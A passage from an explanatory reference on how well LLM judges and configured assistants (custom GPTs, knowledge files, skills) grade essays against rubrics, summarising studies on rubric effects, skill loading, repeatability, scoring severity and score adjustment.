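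This is an extreme test, since no teacher would define "argument" as correct spelling. But a teacher might count referencing under "organisation", and a grader could then apply the usual meaning instead. Renaming the criterion "organisation and referencing" is probably safer than relying on the definition alone.

Definitions have more effect when the model's idea of a category differs only somewhat from the builder's. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested nine models on five sets of online comments, each with its own definition of toxic or hateful speech. Adding the set's own definition, examples or both corrected only 34.8 per cent of the mistakes the models made when given just the category name. But definitions borrowed from other sets did change how many comments the models flagged. Narrow ones made them flag too few, by 7 to 12 percentage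 points, and broad ones mostly made them flag too many, by up to 13. A definition can therefore make a judge stricter or more lenient without correcting its particular mistakes.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the rubric criterion while leaving the answer unchanged. Their judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict in only 16.8 per cent of cases for one set of answers and 32.2 per cent for another. When they kept the rubric and reversed the answer instead, it still changed its verdict in only 37.7 per cent of cases. The judge was evidently weak in general, so we can infer little about stronger models from its failure to respond to the rubric.

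Marked examples can outweigh written definitions. Mishra and colleagues swapped the definitions of two categories, protest and rally, but gave Mistral examples with the old labels. Its F1 under the new definitions was 0.22, and rose to 0.57 when the examples were relabelled to match. In the equivalent test for political violence, relabelling raised F1 from 0.37 to 0.74. If a teacher tightens the history rubric but leaves the sample essays at 8, 12 and 17, the grader may still apply the old standard, so the samples need new marks whenever the rubric changes.

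### When irrelevant text sways the verdict

Extra material can make verdicts worse. In the same study, adding randomly chosen labelled examples lowered F1 in all 12 comparisons, which covered two models and three kinds of text. Examples similar to the text being labelled generally raised it. On manifesto sentences, Mistral scored 0.55 with eight similar examples and 0.51 with 98 examples spread across all the categories.

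Cutting the codebook from 49 entries to 30 did no measurable harm and in one comparison raised F1 from 0.38 to 0.42, although the shorter version sometimes left out the correct entry. A builder has to weigh the possible gain from cutting against the risk of losing an exception. A rubric of a page or two adds little clutter, but with a 250-page handbook the teacher would do better to extract the few pages that affect marking. OpenAI also advises that fewer, more focused documents generally produce more accurate answers, but gives no figures.

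Passages that are nearly relevant may be the most likely to mislead a grader. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026) found that models answering legal questions were more likely to misread or overextend a relevant passage than to take something from an unrelated one. A grader with a course handbook might similarly hold first-year students to a requirement that second-year essays cite at least ten sources. None of these studies measured how far a handbook shifts essay scores.

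### The same rubric in instructions, a file or a skill

No published study appears to have compared a custom assistant's verdicts when the same rubric is placed in its instructions, in a knowledge file or in a skill. The closest studies come from software development and test whether AI agents use the guidance available to them.

*AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, by the software company Vercel, reports tests of a coding agent on features too new to be in its training data. Without documentation, the agent passed 53 per cent of the tests. Installing the documentation as a skill didn't change the pass rate, and in 56 per cent of cases the agent never opened the skill. When explicitly instructed to use the skill, the agent did so in over 95 per cent of cases and passed 79 per cent of the tests. It passed every test when an index of the documentation was in a file that it reads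 on every turn. Placement may not be the only reason, because the index came with its own instruction to consult the documentation, but the results do support naming a grader explicitly each time.

*mimeo* (2026) gave an agent the same profiles of well-known AI experts in two ways, either permanently in the context or as skills that it could open. The agent opened the skill in only 5 of 16 runs, yet its answers covered just as much of the answer key as when it always had the profile in context. The profile evidently made little difference for these tasks.

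Skills load less reliably as more are installed. In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) gave three open models tasks with the relevant skills installed, then added irrelevant skills.

| Irrelevant skills added | Relevant skills that the agent loaded | Runs in which it loaded no skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.5% | 9.2% |
| 10 | 67.8% | 13.0% |
| 100 | 52.9% | 27.9% |
| 1,000 | 27.6% | 50.8% |

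A grader usually needs only one skill. On tasks that needed one skill, the agents loaded the right one 91.9 per cent of the time when no others were installed and 38.0 per cent of the time when 1,000 others were. The main problem was that the descriptions of the irrelevant skills distracted the agents. In a smaller test, replacing the irrelevant skills' names, descriptions and locations with meaningless text of about the same length raised the loading rate from 18.6 to 63.9 per cent. The models could still recognise the right skills in a full library when choosing them was their only task.

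With 1,000 irrelevant skills present, Claude Opus 4.6 loaded 30.9 per cent of the relevant ones, down from 81.3 per cent, but its task success rate fell by less than three percentage points. A teacher who judges a grading skill by whether the marks look reasonable could therefore miss that the skill often isn't loading.

Models also differ widely in how often they use skills. In *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026), setups used skills in anywhere from none to all of 40 audits of blockchain programs, depending mainly on the model, and only one setup used them consistently. *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026) found that some models load skills almost indiscriminately while others rarely load any. A builder should therefore repeat any loading test after changing the model.

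*Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study that may give better figures. It would run 20,400 trials with Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, repeating identical requests to measure how often each model loads a clearly relevant skill and how that rate changes with the skill's name, its description and the wording of the request. The tasks are again in programming.

Loading a skill helps only if its contents are right. *We Ran 250 AI Agent Evals*, from the website builder Wix, compared skills with ordinary documentation. In one family of tasks, agents completed 78 per cent of the tasks with skills and 85 per cent with improved documentation, partly because they closely followed small errors in the skills. An assistant could likewise follow an out-of-date pass mark in a grading skill.

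### How to check whether a file matters

The easiest check is to ask for a quotation behind each score, as in OpenAI's sample instructions. An exact quotation of distinctive wording is good evidence that the text was in the context, but not that it decided the score, because a model may choose a quotation to suit a score it would have given anyway. A cited answer can also be wrong. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested two products that answer from retrieved documents, CustomGPT.ai and Gemini, with 3,000 questions each. Excluding questions designed to have no answer in the documents, CustomGPT.ai gave 64 wrong answers and Gemini gave 70, nearly all of them with sources.

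Asking for quotations can still improve the verdicts. The traffic-law system made 13 serious errors when it gave a verdict directly, but 5 when it first restated the claim, quoted the law and compared the two. Overall accuracy was the same because the system also gave no verdict more often. A grader's instructions could likewise require it to quote the rule and the matching passage of the essay before giving a score.

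A stronger check is to add a rule to the file that no model would apply by itself. The teacher could temporarily add "an essay that does not mention a river scores 0 for organisation" and submit a few good essays with and without rivers. If only the essays without rivers get 0, the model received the rule and applied it. But such an odd, clear-cut rule is easier to follow than the difference between supporting "most" claims and "every main" one. A pass also covers only that part of the file, so the teacher should repeat the test with the rule near the end. If the rule doesn't affect the scores, either the search missed it or the model received it but didn't apply it. Adding a code word beside the rule, with an instruction to print it, helps to distinguish these cases. If the code word appears but the score doesn't change, the model received the text but didn't apply the rule.

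The third check is to remove the file and mark the same work again. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) reports a study with this design. Four models marked the same student answers with and without the rubric, and had the course materials and maximum marks both times. A teacher who copies the design would also need to delete any copy of the rubric from the grader's instructions and start a new session for each essay.

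Scores can vary between sessions even when nothing has changed, so comparing one run with the file to one run without it proves little. Suppose the teacher has the assistant mark 20 essays twice with the file and once without it. If the two runs with the file differ by an average of 0.9 points per essay, and the run without it differs from them by 1.0, the file has no visible effect. A difference of 2.6 points would be good evidence of an effect, but it would not show that the effect is the intended one, since the wrong definitions in Casanova's study also shifted verdicts. To check that, the teacher has to compare the scores with and without the file to their own marks.

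If the scores don't change, the model may not be using the rubric, or it may already grade in much the same way without it. The teacher can tell which is true by including essays that should score differently under the rubric than under ordinary marking, such as the document commentary that uses only one source.

A failed test is also worth repeating on another day. In *Uploaded files work. Knowledge files don't*, another post on OpenAI's forum, a builder describes a GPT for school administrators that searched its knowledge file twice, opened it and reported no specific rules for visitors. When the builder uploaded the same file to the chat, the GPT found the rules. By a later morning the knowledge file also worked, and the builder blamed the problem on custom GPTs still being in beta.

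## Does a configured assistant judge better than plain chat?

Configured assistants usually agree with their builders more than plain chat does, but the evidence is limited. Researchers found the largest gains when they tested an assistant on work they had already used to revise it, or on texts they had written themselves. Two studies tested a configured ChatGPT on work that was new to it, and both found little agreement with human judges.

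### Custom GPTs compared with plain chat

*The application of GPT-4 in grading design university students' assignment* (Huang, Willems and Poon, 2024) compared GPT-4's marks for ten first-year projects with those of two instructors, an engineer and an architect, at a university in Singapore. Each student had designed lighting for a problem spot, such as a dark hallway, and submitted two posters. Each project could earn up to 15 marks for the design goal, 35 for the site drawing and 50 for an analysis of how people used the place.

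In the first round, ordinary ChatGPT had only a short description of each criterion and its maximum mark. In the second, a custom GPT had the instructors' rubric. In the third, it also had an example both instructors considered good. The figures below are calculated from the individual marks in the study's appendix.

| Version | Average mark | ICC with the instructors' average | Correlation with the instructors' average |
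|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | 91.8 | 0.19 | 0.87 |
| Custom GPT with rubric | 82.8 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Custom GPT with rubric and example | 82.4 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Configuration raised the ICC a great deal but didn't raise the correlation. Plain chat's marks already correlated with the instructors' about as closely as the final version's did, but they were too high, all between 82 and 95, while the instructors' average was 74.8. The rubric and the example mainly made GPT-4 less lenient and spread its marks out.

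Even this result depends heavily on one project, which both instructors and all three versions marked lowest. Without it, the rubric-only version's ICC falls from 0.57 to about zero, and the final version's falls from 0.73 to 0.39.

Some of the study's published figures don't match these marks. The formula that reproduces its figures for the custom GPT's agreement with the instructors gives lower ICCs for plain chat than all those the study reports. For example, plain chat's ICC with the instructors' average comes out at 0.19, not 0.26. More importantly, the study puts the two instructors' agreement with each other at 0.167, but their marks give 0.46 and a correlation of 0.87. The instructors largely agreed on which projects were better, but the architect marked nearly 17 points lower on average, so their average doesn't reflect the standard either of them used.

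The researchers also told GPT-4 to mark as an architect or as an engineer. Going by the marks in the appendix, adding the rubric raised its agreement with the architect from 0.12 to 0.39 but barely changed its agreement with the engineer, from 0.23 to 0.24. Adding the example raised the figures to 0.72 and 0.56, so the full configuration did much better than plain chat in both roles. The researchers report that the rubric lowered agreement with the engineer, but only because they put plain chat's figure at 0.54, which doesn't match the marks.

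Huang and colleagues say in their abstract that the custom GPT's agreement with itself over time was 0.65 to 0.78. But in the section reporting this test, they say they used general GPT, and the marks from the first of the test's three dates are identical to the plain-chat marks from the first round. The figures therefore describe plain chat and don't show whether configuring GPT-4 makes its marks more repeatable.

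Demir and Çüm (2026), in *Rubric-Based Assessment of Narrative Texts via Human-AI Collaboration*, did test this and found a much larger advantage for a custom GPT. The GPT marked stories in Turkish by the education ministry's rubric, which has eight categories with three levels each. To set it up, the researchers gave it a role and the rubric, questioned it about the criteria, showed it sentences worth 1, 2 or 3 points, uploaded pages with deliberate formatting errors and had it practise on whole stories. They repeated steps with new examples when its scores were wrong. The custom GPT and default ChatGPT then each marked 114 stories three times.

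Demir and Çüm measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The scale works like kappa's, but alpha can handle more than two sets of scores. They treat anything below 0.67 as low. The table gives the range across the eight categories.

| Version | Agreement with the correct scores | Agreement across the three markings |
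|---|---|---|
| Custom GPT | 0.76 to 0.94 | 0.80 to 0.96 |
| Default ChatGPT | 0.16 to 0.51 | 0.40 to 0.63 |

The "correct" scores were the ones the researchers intended when they wrote the 114 stories, not marks that teachers had given to students' work. They wrote each story to deserve a particular score, for example by leaving out the title or the setting. Three experts checked a sample and agreed with more than 90 per cent of the scores. Deliberate flaws are probably easier to spot than the ones in real students' writing. The researchers also wrote the test and configured the GPT, so the GPT's examples conveyed their own idea of each level.

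The comparison may also have been unfair to default ChatGPT. Both versions scored by the rubric, but the study does not give the prompt used for default ChatGPT or name the model used for either version. Default ChatGPT sometimes added a title to an untitled story and then scored that title, a mistake that one extra instruction might have prevented. It also began to give very different stories similar scores as it marked more of them, perhaps partly because it was marking too many in one conversation.

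Other comparisons of custom GPTs with plain chat come from exams, where the model answers questions instead of judging work. In *Performance of Novel GPT-4 in Otolaryngology Knowledge Assessment*, a custom GPT answered 81.3 per cent of 150 questions on ear, nose and throat medicine correctly, and standard GPT-4 answered 72.0 per cent correctly. *Assessment of ChatGPT-4 in Family Medicine Board Examinations* found that a custom version scored 88.7 per cent and the regular one 87.3 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Exam questions have right answers, so these results are weak evidence of how well a custom GPT applies a rubric.

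### Adding a rubric to ordinary chat

A builder can also paste a rubric into an ordinary chat instead of making a custom GPT. *ChatGPT as a Stable and Fair Tool for Automated Essay Scoring* (García-Varela, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2025) studied this using short quizzes taken by 40 students in a marketing course at a Chilean engineering school. The researchers had GPT-4o grade the same answer repeatedly, each time in a new chat, and checked whether the grade and the criteria stayed the same.

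Without a rubric, GPT-4o's criteria and grades both varied across ten chats. It used five or six criteria in each chat, but included originality in only some chats. In two chats, it used the same criteria but gave different grades, 8 and 8.5.

The teacher's rubric reduced the variation between chats but did not eliminate it. With the rubric, GPT-4o applied all five of the teacher's criteria in all ten chats. It also always added one of its own, whether the student had justified the answer. In two chats it added further criteria, such as clarity or depth of analysis, and the grade changed.

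The researchers then defined each criterion and its permitted scores precisely, wrote examples for every score, specified the answer format and told GPT-4o to use no other criteria. With the new prompt, all ten chats gave the same grade. The prompt also specified a "temperature" of 0.1, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Typing the value into a chat message presumably doesn't change the setting, so the improvement probably came from the other changes.

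This worked for one student's answer, but when the researchers applied the method to ten students, some students' grades still varied. They had to add decision tables, which replace the description of each level with a series of yes/no questions. For the evidence criterion in the example history rubric, the first question could be whether the essay cites anything. If it doesn't, it gets 0. The next could be whether it cites more than one source. If it doesn't, it gets 2, and so on up the scale. The researchers kept revising the tables and examples until each student's grade stayed the same across five separate chats.

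Later tests were less successful:

| Test | Students | One grade in all five chats | Two different grades | Three or more grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables and examples, after revision on the same students | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Tables and examples, with ten new students and an updated GPT-4o | 20 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Tables without examples | 20 | 7 | 11 | 2 |
| New quiz and new students, with tables written by another model, o1 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |

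These figures measure only repeatability, because the researchers did not compare the grades with a teacher's. A grader that gave every student a 5 would be perfectly consistent but often wrong.

The method also takes a lot of work. García-Varela and colleagues say it needs minimal human intervention, but one referee, in the paper's published reviews, called that questionable because of the extensive rubric development. The researchers themselves compare the effort of writing and updating enough examples for perfect consistency to that of collecting data to retrain a model.

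### Tuning and testing on the same work

When a builder revises an assistant until it judges a particular set of essays well, its score on those essays overstates how well it will judge other essays. Although some revisions fix real faults, others only happen to suit that set.

When several versions of a grader are tested on only a few essays, one can score well by chance. Suppose the history teacher tries five versions on the same ten essays, and each version matches the teacher's pass or fail verdict 70 per cent of the time in the long run. If their errors are independent, there is a 55 per cent chance that at least one version matches the teacher on nine or ten essays. The teacher would naturally keep that version and expect it to be right 90 per cent of the time, although it is no better than the other four. With 100 essays, there is almost no chance that any of the five would reach 90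 per cent. Real versions of one grader share many errors, which makes the effect smaller.

The Chilean results probably show this effect. García-Varela and colleagues name two of the original ten students whose grades became inconsistent after the update to GPT-4o. If those were the only two, eight of the ten answers used in tuning still got the same grade in all five chats, compared with four of the ten new answers. The update can't explain that gap, because GPT-4o produced both sets of grades.

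Huang and colleagues scored the same ten projects in every round, so they had no new projects to check the final version on. Demir and Çüm don't say whether their practice stories were separate from the 114 in the test.

Gray and Fragoso-Diaz (2026), in *Adoption of Large Language Model for Improving Grading Timing*, avoided most of this problem. They built a custom GPT on GPT-5.2 to rate student papers from an engineering economics course in Texas. The papers were about ethical dilemmas, such as nepotism at work. The GPT's instructions contained a rubric with a single 0-to-4 scale. The researchers also attached the assignment and sample papers, which they had written with ChatGPT's help to illustrate the ratings. They tested the GPT on 69 real student papers. Two instructors rated each paper separately and then agreed on a rating.

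The researchers hoped for a kappa above 0.6 but got 0.17, or 0.25 with partial credit for near misses. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.13. The GPT gave the same rating as the instructors on 29 of the 69 papers, or 42 per cent, when chance alone would have produced 30 per cent agreement. It rated 38 papers lower than the instructors did and only two higher.

The GPT's severity explains only part of its disagreement with the instructors. The instructors gave 30 papers the top rating of 4, and the GPT gave six of these a 4, twelve a 3 and twelve a 2. Raising all its ratings by one level, up to the maximum of 4, would remove the severity but increase the exact matches only from 29 to 30. The rubric's wording may be part of the cause, since a 4 requires a "comprehensive" understanding of all the ethical issues and a 3 a "good" understanding of the main ones. Instructors who know their students' usual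 work can use that knowledge to interpret those words, but the GPT can't.

A medical study planned to separate tuning from testing more strictly. Researchers who combine the results of clinical trials first judge each trial's risk of bias, the risk that flaws in its design or conduct distorted the result. *Using a large language model (ChatGPT) to assess risk of bias*, the study's plan, describes selecting 100 trials that human reviewers had already rated, using 25 to help write the prompt and testing it on the other 75.

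In *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, ChatGPT agreed with the human rating of low, uncertain or high risk on 50.7 per cent of those 75 trials. Agreement by chance would have been 37.1 per cent, so kappa was 0.215. The reviewers rated 53 of the trials high risk, so a judge who rated every trial high risk would have agreed with them on 71 per cent. ChatGPT rated 12 of those 53 trials low risk. It read only the text about each trial's methods, while the human reviewers may have had more information.

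Neither study included plain chat, so configuration may still have improved the verdicts. The studies do show that an assistant given a rubric, sample papers or a carefully written prompt can still reach verdicts very different from those of the judges it is meant to match.

A teacher can copy the medical design with a few dozen marked essays, for example by revising the grader on 15 of them and then testing it once on 30 others. If the teacher changes the instructions in response to that test, those 30 essays have also been used for tuning, and the next test needs new ones.

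### Rubric, examples, revision or model?

Most of these studies changed several things at once, so it is hard to say what helped. Huang and colleagues came closest to separating the rubric from the example. The ICC rose by 0.38 with the rubric and by 0.16 with the example, but correlation fell with the rubric and recovered with the example. The configuration clearly affected the marks. One project got 94 from plain chat, 67 with the rubric and 82 with the example, while plain chat's marks for any one project never differed by more than four points between dates. But ten projects are too few to tell which change brought GPT-4's marks closer to the instructors'.

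If default ChatGPT did have the rubric in Demir and Çüm's study, the custom GPT's advantage came from the examples, the extra instructions and the repeated revision. Demir and Çüm didn't test a version with only some of these. They found that long examples could confuse the GPT and short, clear ones worked better.

In the Chilean study, removing all the examples cut the number of students with fully consistent grades from 12 to 7 out of 20, but keeping only three examples for each score worked less well than having none. The researchers had picked those three arbitrarily from examples they considered representative, so a few badly chosen examples may be worse than a good decision table alone. The sample papers in Gray and Fragoso-Diaz's custom GPT did not produce good agreement either. However, *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026)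 found that adding examples and context to essay rubrics brought GPT's scores closer to those of human raters, significantly so in most cases.

A change in the underlying model can also be mistaken for a success or failure of the configuration. In the Chilean study, OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 12 or 13 February 2025, between the test on ten students and the test on twenty. Several of the original ten then got different grades from the same rubric and prompt. Gray and Fragoso-Diaz changed the model themselves. In their 2025 study, *Comparing Feedback from AI and Human Instructor in an Engineering Economics Course*, they ran a model on their own computers with a rubric and also found only slight agreement. A newer model and sample papers together did not produce a clear improvement.

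*Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review* shows how much the choice of model can matter. The researchers built custom GPTs to extract key facts from Japanese research plans for ethics committees. The assistant extracted the research aims and background correctly in 30 per cent of ten trials with GPT-4, and in 80 per cent with GPT-4o. Extracting facts is a different task from judging quality, but a builder who had changed the instructions along with the model could easily have credited the instructions for the improvement.

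### Screening and classification outside education

Written criteria also help models sort research papers. In *StudyTypeTeller*, researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 classify papers into 14 types of study, such as animal experiments and different kinds of clinical trial. They tried every prompt on GPT-3.5 and only the most promising ones on GPT-4. The prompt without any context did worst, and the one with the complete guidelines that human annotators used came second. As with the Chilean decision tables, dividing the judgement into smaller questions helped. The best prompt first asked whether the paper reported an animal study and then asked for a narrower type.

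Even so, the highest F1 for the 14 types was 0.65, compared with up to 0.99 for separating animal studies from everything else. Fine distinctions evidently remain hard even with a written guide. Similarly, the detailed Bluesky policy improved moderation but still left many errors.

Screening papers for evidence reviews is the most thoroughly tested use of this kind. Researchers write down which studies count, then check hundreds or thousands of papers against those criteria. A screener is judged by its sensitivity, the share of eligible papers it keeps, and its specificity, the share of ineligible papers it rejects.

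*Accelerating the pace and accuracy of systematic reviews using AI* tested Review Copilot, a program that sends papers to GPT-4, on four published reviews. Compared with the human decisions, its sensitivity was 99.2 per cent for titles and abstracts and 97.6 per cent for full papers. Its specificity was 83.6 per cent for abstracts but only 47.4 per cent for full papers. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 full papers were eligible, the program would keep about 98 eligible papers and 473 ineligible ones, so people would still have to read about 571.

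Other AI screeners have also included too many reports. In *Artificial Intelligence for Evidence Synthesis of Emerging Biologics to Improve Skeletal Health*, a review of treatments for brittle bone disease, GPT-4o judged 52 reports eligible, while human reviewers accepted only 18.

The best screening result comes from *Human-Comparable Sensitivity of Large Language Models in Identifying Eligible Studies*. The researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 check each paper's design, then its patients, then its treatments, and keep only papers that passed all three checks. According to *Faster but Not Truer, Part 1*, a survey of such studies, GPT-4 reached a sensitivity of 96.2 per cent and a specificity of 99.6 per cent after adjustment. But the researchers tested it on two of their own earlier reviews. They also used different prompts for each review, although GPT-4 tailored these without manual adjustments.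 Nobody has independently reproduced the result at scale.

The same survey describes much weaker results elsewhere. One team tested different setups on 22,665 papers and found specificities between 25.8 and 80.4 per cent. The worst setup let through 10,279 papers it should have rejected. Another team found that GPT-4 caught only 42 per cent of eligible papers. Its kappa with the human reviewers was 0.34, compared with 0.77 between the reviewers themselves. Performance varied more between reviews than between models, so a prompt that worked on one review may not work on the next. The survey recommends using a model only as a second screener, with a person settling the disagreements.

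## How closely do its scores match those of trained people?

Model judges agree moderately well with trained people about which essays are better, but many mark to a very different standard. The difference can decide whether most of a class passes. The most thorough test is an audit, *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), which compared 12 models with human markers on 2,377 essays in two languages. No study in this section tested a custom assistant with its rubric in a knowledge file. The researchers gave the rubric directly to general models, so the results show how the underlying models judge when they have certainly received the rubric.

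### How the audit worked

The essays came from two public collections. Sunkavalli took 977 from a collection of Portuguese practice essays for the ENEM, the exam that most Brazilian universities use for admission. These essays cover eight topics, and each has five scores from 0 to 200, in steps of 40, for skills such as formal grammar and the use of evidence, for a total out of 1,000. The other 1,400 essays are by American school students and come from a 2012 competition called ASAP. Two trained raters had scored each American essay independently, so Sunkavalli could compare the gap between a model and a person with the gap between two people.

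The panel consisted of six Claude models from Anthropic, three models from Amazon, two from Meta and one from Alibaba. Every model scored every Portuguese essay at least three times. Eleven did the same for the English essays, but the twelfth became unavailable partway through. All the models marked the same essays, so none could seem harsh merely because it had received weaker ones.

Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and the rules of analysis before collecting any scores, which prevents a researcher from choosing the analysis with the most striking result. The tests of pass marks and score adjustment came later and lack this protection. The audit limited each reply to 100 tokens, too few for a model to reason about an essay before scoring it, and a grader that does so may behave differently.

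### Similar rankings, different standards

On the Portuguese essays, all 12 models had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56. Anyone choosing a model by correlation would have seen little difference between them. Yet their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below it, a spread of 219 points. Six of the models show the pattern:

| Model | Average difference from the human score | Correlation with the human score |
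|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked the essays about equally well, but their scores differed on average by 44 points on each of the five skills, more than one score level. On the 20-point scale of the example history course, the same gap would be more than four points.

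Trained people differ far less in severity than the models do. On the English essays, the two human raters' average scores differed by no more than 1 per cent of the score range, while the models' averages were spread over 15 to 33 per cent of it. Eleven judges will naturally cover a wider range than two, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, which don't grow in this way with the number of judges. By that measure, the models' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the trained raters'. Presumably training had given the raters a common standard, which the models did not get from a rubric in a prompt.

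The models came closer to people in ranking the English essays. The best model's correlation with one rater ranged from 0.51 to 0.69 across the essay sets, compared with 0.62 to 0.77 for the other rater. On one set, the best model's correlation was higher than the second rater's. But Sunkavalli also measured the size of the errors, and on three of the four sets the best model's scores were further from the human scores than the two raters' scores were from each other.

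All 11 models marked the English essays more severely than the raters did, and the custom GPT in the Texas engineering course was also more severe than human raters. But some models are more lenient than people. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) had 18 open models score 1,000 essays by American students on a scale of 1 to 6. On average, twelve were stricter than the human raters and six were more lenient. Two versions of DeepSeek V4 differed by a third of a point.

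Models can be severe outside essay marking too. *Rating the Raters* (2026) compared models with people at labelling hateful comments. Every model flagged comments more readily than the median human rater, and models from the same company could differ widely. An office that uses an assistant to screen documents should therefore expect it to apply its own standard.

### Scores that bunch in the middle

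A judge can be too strict with some essays and too generous with others. The most common form is score compression, where the judge uses a narrower part of the scale than people do, so weak work scores too high and strong work too low. The Portuguese results look like a severe case. On average, the models scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it.

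Some of this is probably an illusion. Suppose a hundred essays all deserve 12 out of 20, but a hurried teacher gives some of them 10 and others 14. A perfect grader gives every essay 12. If we sort the essays by the teacher's marks, the grader seems two points too generous to the "weak" essays and two points too harsh on the "strong" ones, although all the errors are the teacher's. This is an example of regression to the mean. Extreme marks are often partly due to the marker erring in that direction, so an independent second mark will, on average, be less extreme.

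Researchers can tell real compression from apparent compression if they have two human raters. Sunkavalli grouped the English essays by one rater's scores and compared the models with the other rater, whose errors were unrelated to the grouping. In the invented example, a second teacher's marks would average 12 in both groups, the same as the grader's, so the apparent compression would disappear.

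The effect remained on two of the four English sets, where all 11 models compressed the scores. A third set showed no compression. On the fourth, made up of long narratives, the pattern was reversed, and the models tended to be harsher on weak essays than on strong ones. The Portuguese essays have only one human score each, so this check is impossible there, and Sunkavalli treats the figures of 62 and 216 points as upper bounds.

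Compression was much more uniform in Rangel and Davalos's test. The 18 models gave a 2, 3 or 4 in 97 per cent of cases, compared with 85 per cent for people. They gave an average of 4.00 to essays that people had given the top score of 6. Random errors spread human scores out, which could explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. Agreement between human raters on these essays is about 0.745. If we treat that figure as the share of variation in human scores that reflects real quality, a perfect grader's scores would have about 86 per cent of the human spread (the square root of 0.745). The typical model's scores had 62 per cent of the human spread.

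An assistant whose scores cluster too closely around the average can match teachers' average score and still be a poor match on individual essays. Lundgren (2024), in *Large Language Models in Student Assessment*, had GPT-4 grade 60 master's essays in political science from 1 to 7. With the grading criteria in the prompt, its average grade was 5.03, almost the same as the teachers' 4.95. But its standard deviation was 0.45, compared with 1.47 for the teachers, and it gave only a quarter of the essays the same grade as the teachers did. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the example shows why a teacher should check the best and worst essays separately as well as comparing averages.

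### Who passes and who fails

Severe scoring does the most harm when a score has to reach a pass mark. Sunkavalli set a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000 for the Portuguese essays and compared the human scores with those from Nova Lite, the most severe of the cheaper models. In 56 per cent of all the essays, the human score was a pass and the model's was a fail. The reverse happened in only 1 per cent.

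Sunkavalli then tried adjusting the scores. The simplest method takes a set of essays that people have already scored, called an anchor set, finds the average gap between the model's scores and the human ones, and adds it to the model's other scores. With 100 anchor essays, the share of essays wrongly failed fell from 56 to 10 per cent, but the share wrongly passed rose from 1 to 16 per cent. Overall, wrong verdicts fell from 57 to 26 per cent. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the 12 models should make pass-or-fail decisions unaided, even after adjustment.

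These figures treat the human score as correct, and the Portuguese scores come from practice websites. The result was similar on a set of English essays, where the reference scores came from a trained rater and the pass mark was 4 out of 6. Essays that this rater passed but the unadjusted model failed made up 11 to 86 per cent of the set, depending on the model, with a median of 66 per cent. Essays that this rater passed but the other trained rater failed made up 4 per cent.

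### What score adjustment can and cannot correct

The five essays from the start of this reference can show why adjustment leaves so many errors. One grader scored them severely and another erratically. Suppose a third grader has both faults. The pass mark is 12.

| Essay | Teacher | Severe and erratic grader | After adding 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, fail | 7, fail | 12, pass |
| B | 12, pass | 4, fail | 9, fail |
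| C | 14, pass | 9, fail | 14, pass |
| D | 16, pass | 14, pass | 19, pass |
| E | 19, pass | 11, fail | 16, pass |

Before adjustment, the grader fails essays B, C and E, which the teacher passes. Its average is five points too low, so the teacher adds five to every score. C and E now pass, but B still fails, and A passes when it shouldn't. The grader scored A above B and the teacher did the opposite, so adding the same number to both can't correct their order.

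The same split applies to the size of the errors:

average squared error = (average difference)² + variance of the differences

The invented grader's average squared error is 32.2, of which 25 is the square of its average difference. Shifting every score by the same constant removes the 25 and leaves the other 7.2. On the Portuguese essays, Nova Lite's typical error (the square root of its average squared error) was 216 points, and its average difference was 148. Subtracting 148² from 216² and taking the square root leaves 157 points of error that no constant can remove.

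By the same calculation, all 12 models would have between 153 and 181 points of error left. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most severe model on these essays, would have the least, and Llama 3.3, whose average score was among the closest to the human average, would have the most. A builder who rejected Claude Sonnet 4.6 for its severity would lose the model whose errors are the most correctable.

Some of the remaining error comes from the people who marked the essays, but the models also disagree with one another. Differences in how harshly the models mark overall accounted for 17 per cent of the variation in their scores, and disagreements about particular essays accounted for another 14 per cent. Averaging several scores from the same model for each essay makes the result steadier but doesn't remove either kind of difference.

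A small anchor set can remove most of the offset. Averaged over the 12 models, the typical error was 191 points without adjustment, 167 with 10 anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. A teacher who has marked 30 essays can get nearly as much benefit as one who has marked 100.

More elaborate methods gained little. Sunkavalli also fitted a straight line, which can stretch compressed scores as well as raise them. This reduced the typical error to 154, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Matching the whole distribution of the model's scores to the human one gave an error of 178, worse than the simple constant, because the method fitted chance quirks of the anchor essays. Rangel and Davalos used 100 scored essays to set new boundaries between the six score levels for their best model, but its quadratic weighted kappa fell from 0.575 to 0.538.

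The correction for one assignment may be wrong for the next. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B marked one set of English essays 1 per cent of the scale below the human raters and another set 32 per cent below. In English, rewording the rubric even changed which models were the most severe. The history teacher would need new anchor essays for the document commentary, and probably again after any change to the rubric or the model.

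### Why some studies find much closer agreement

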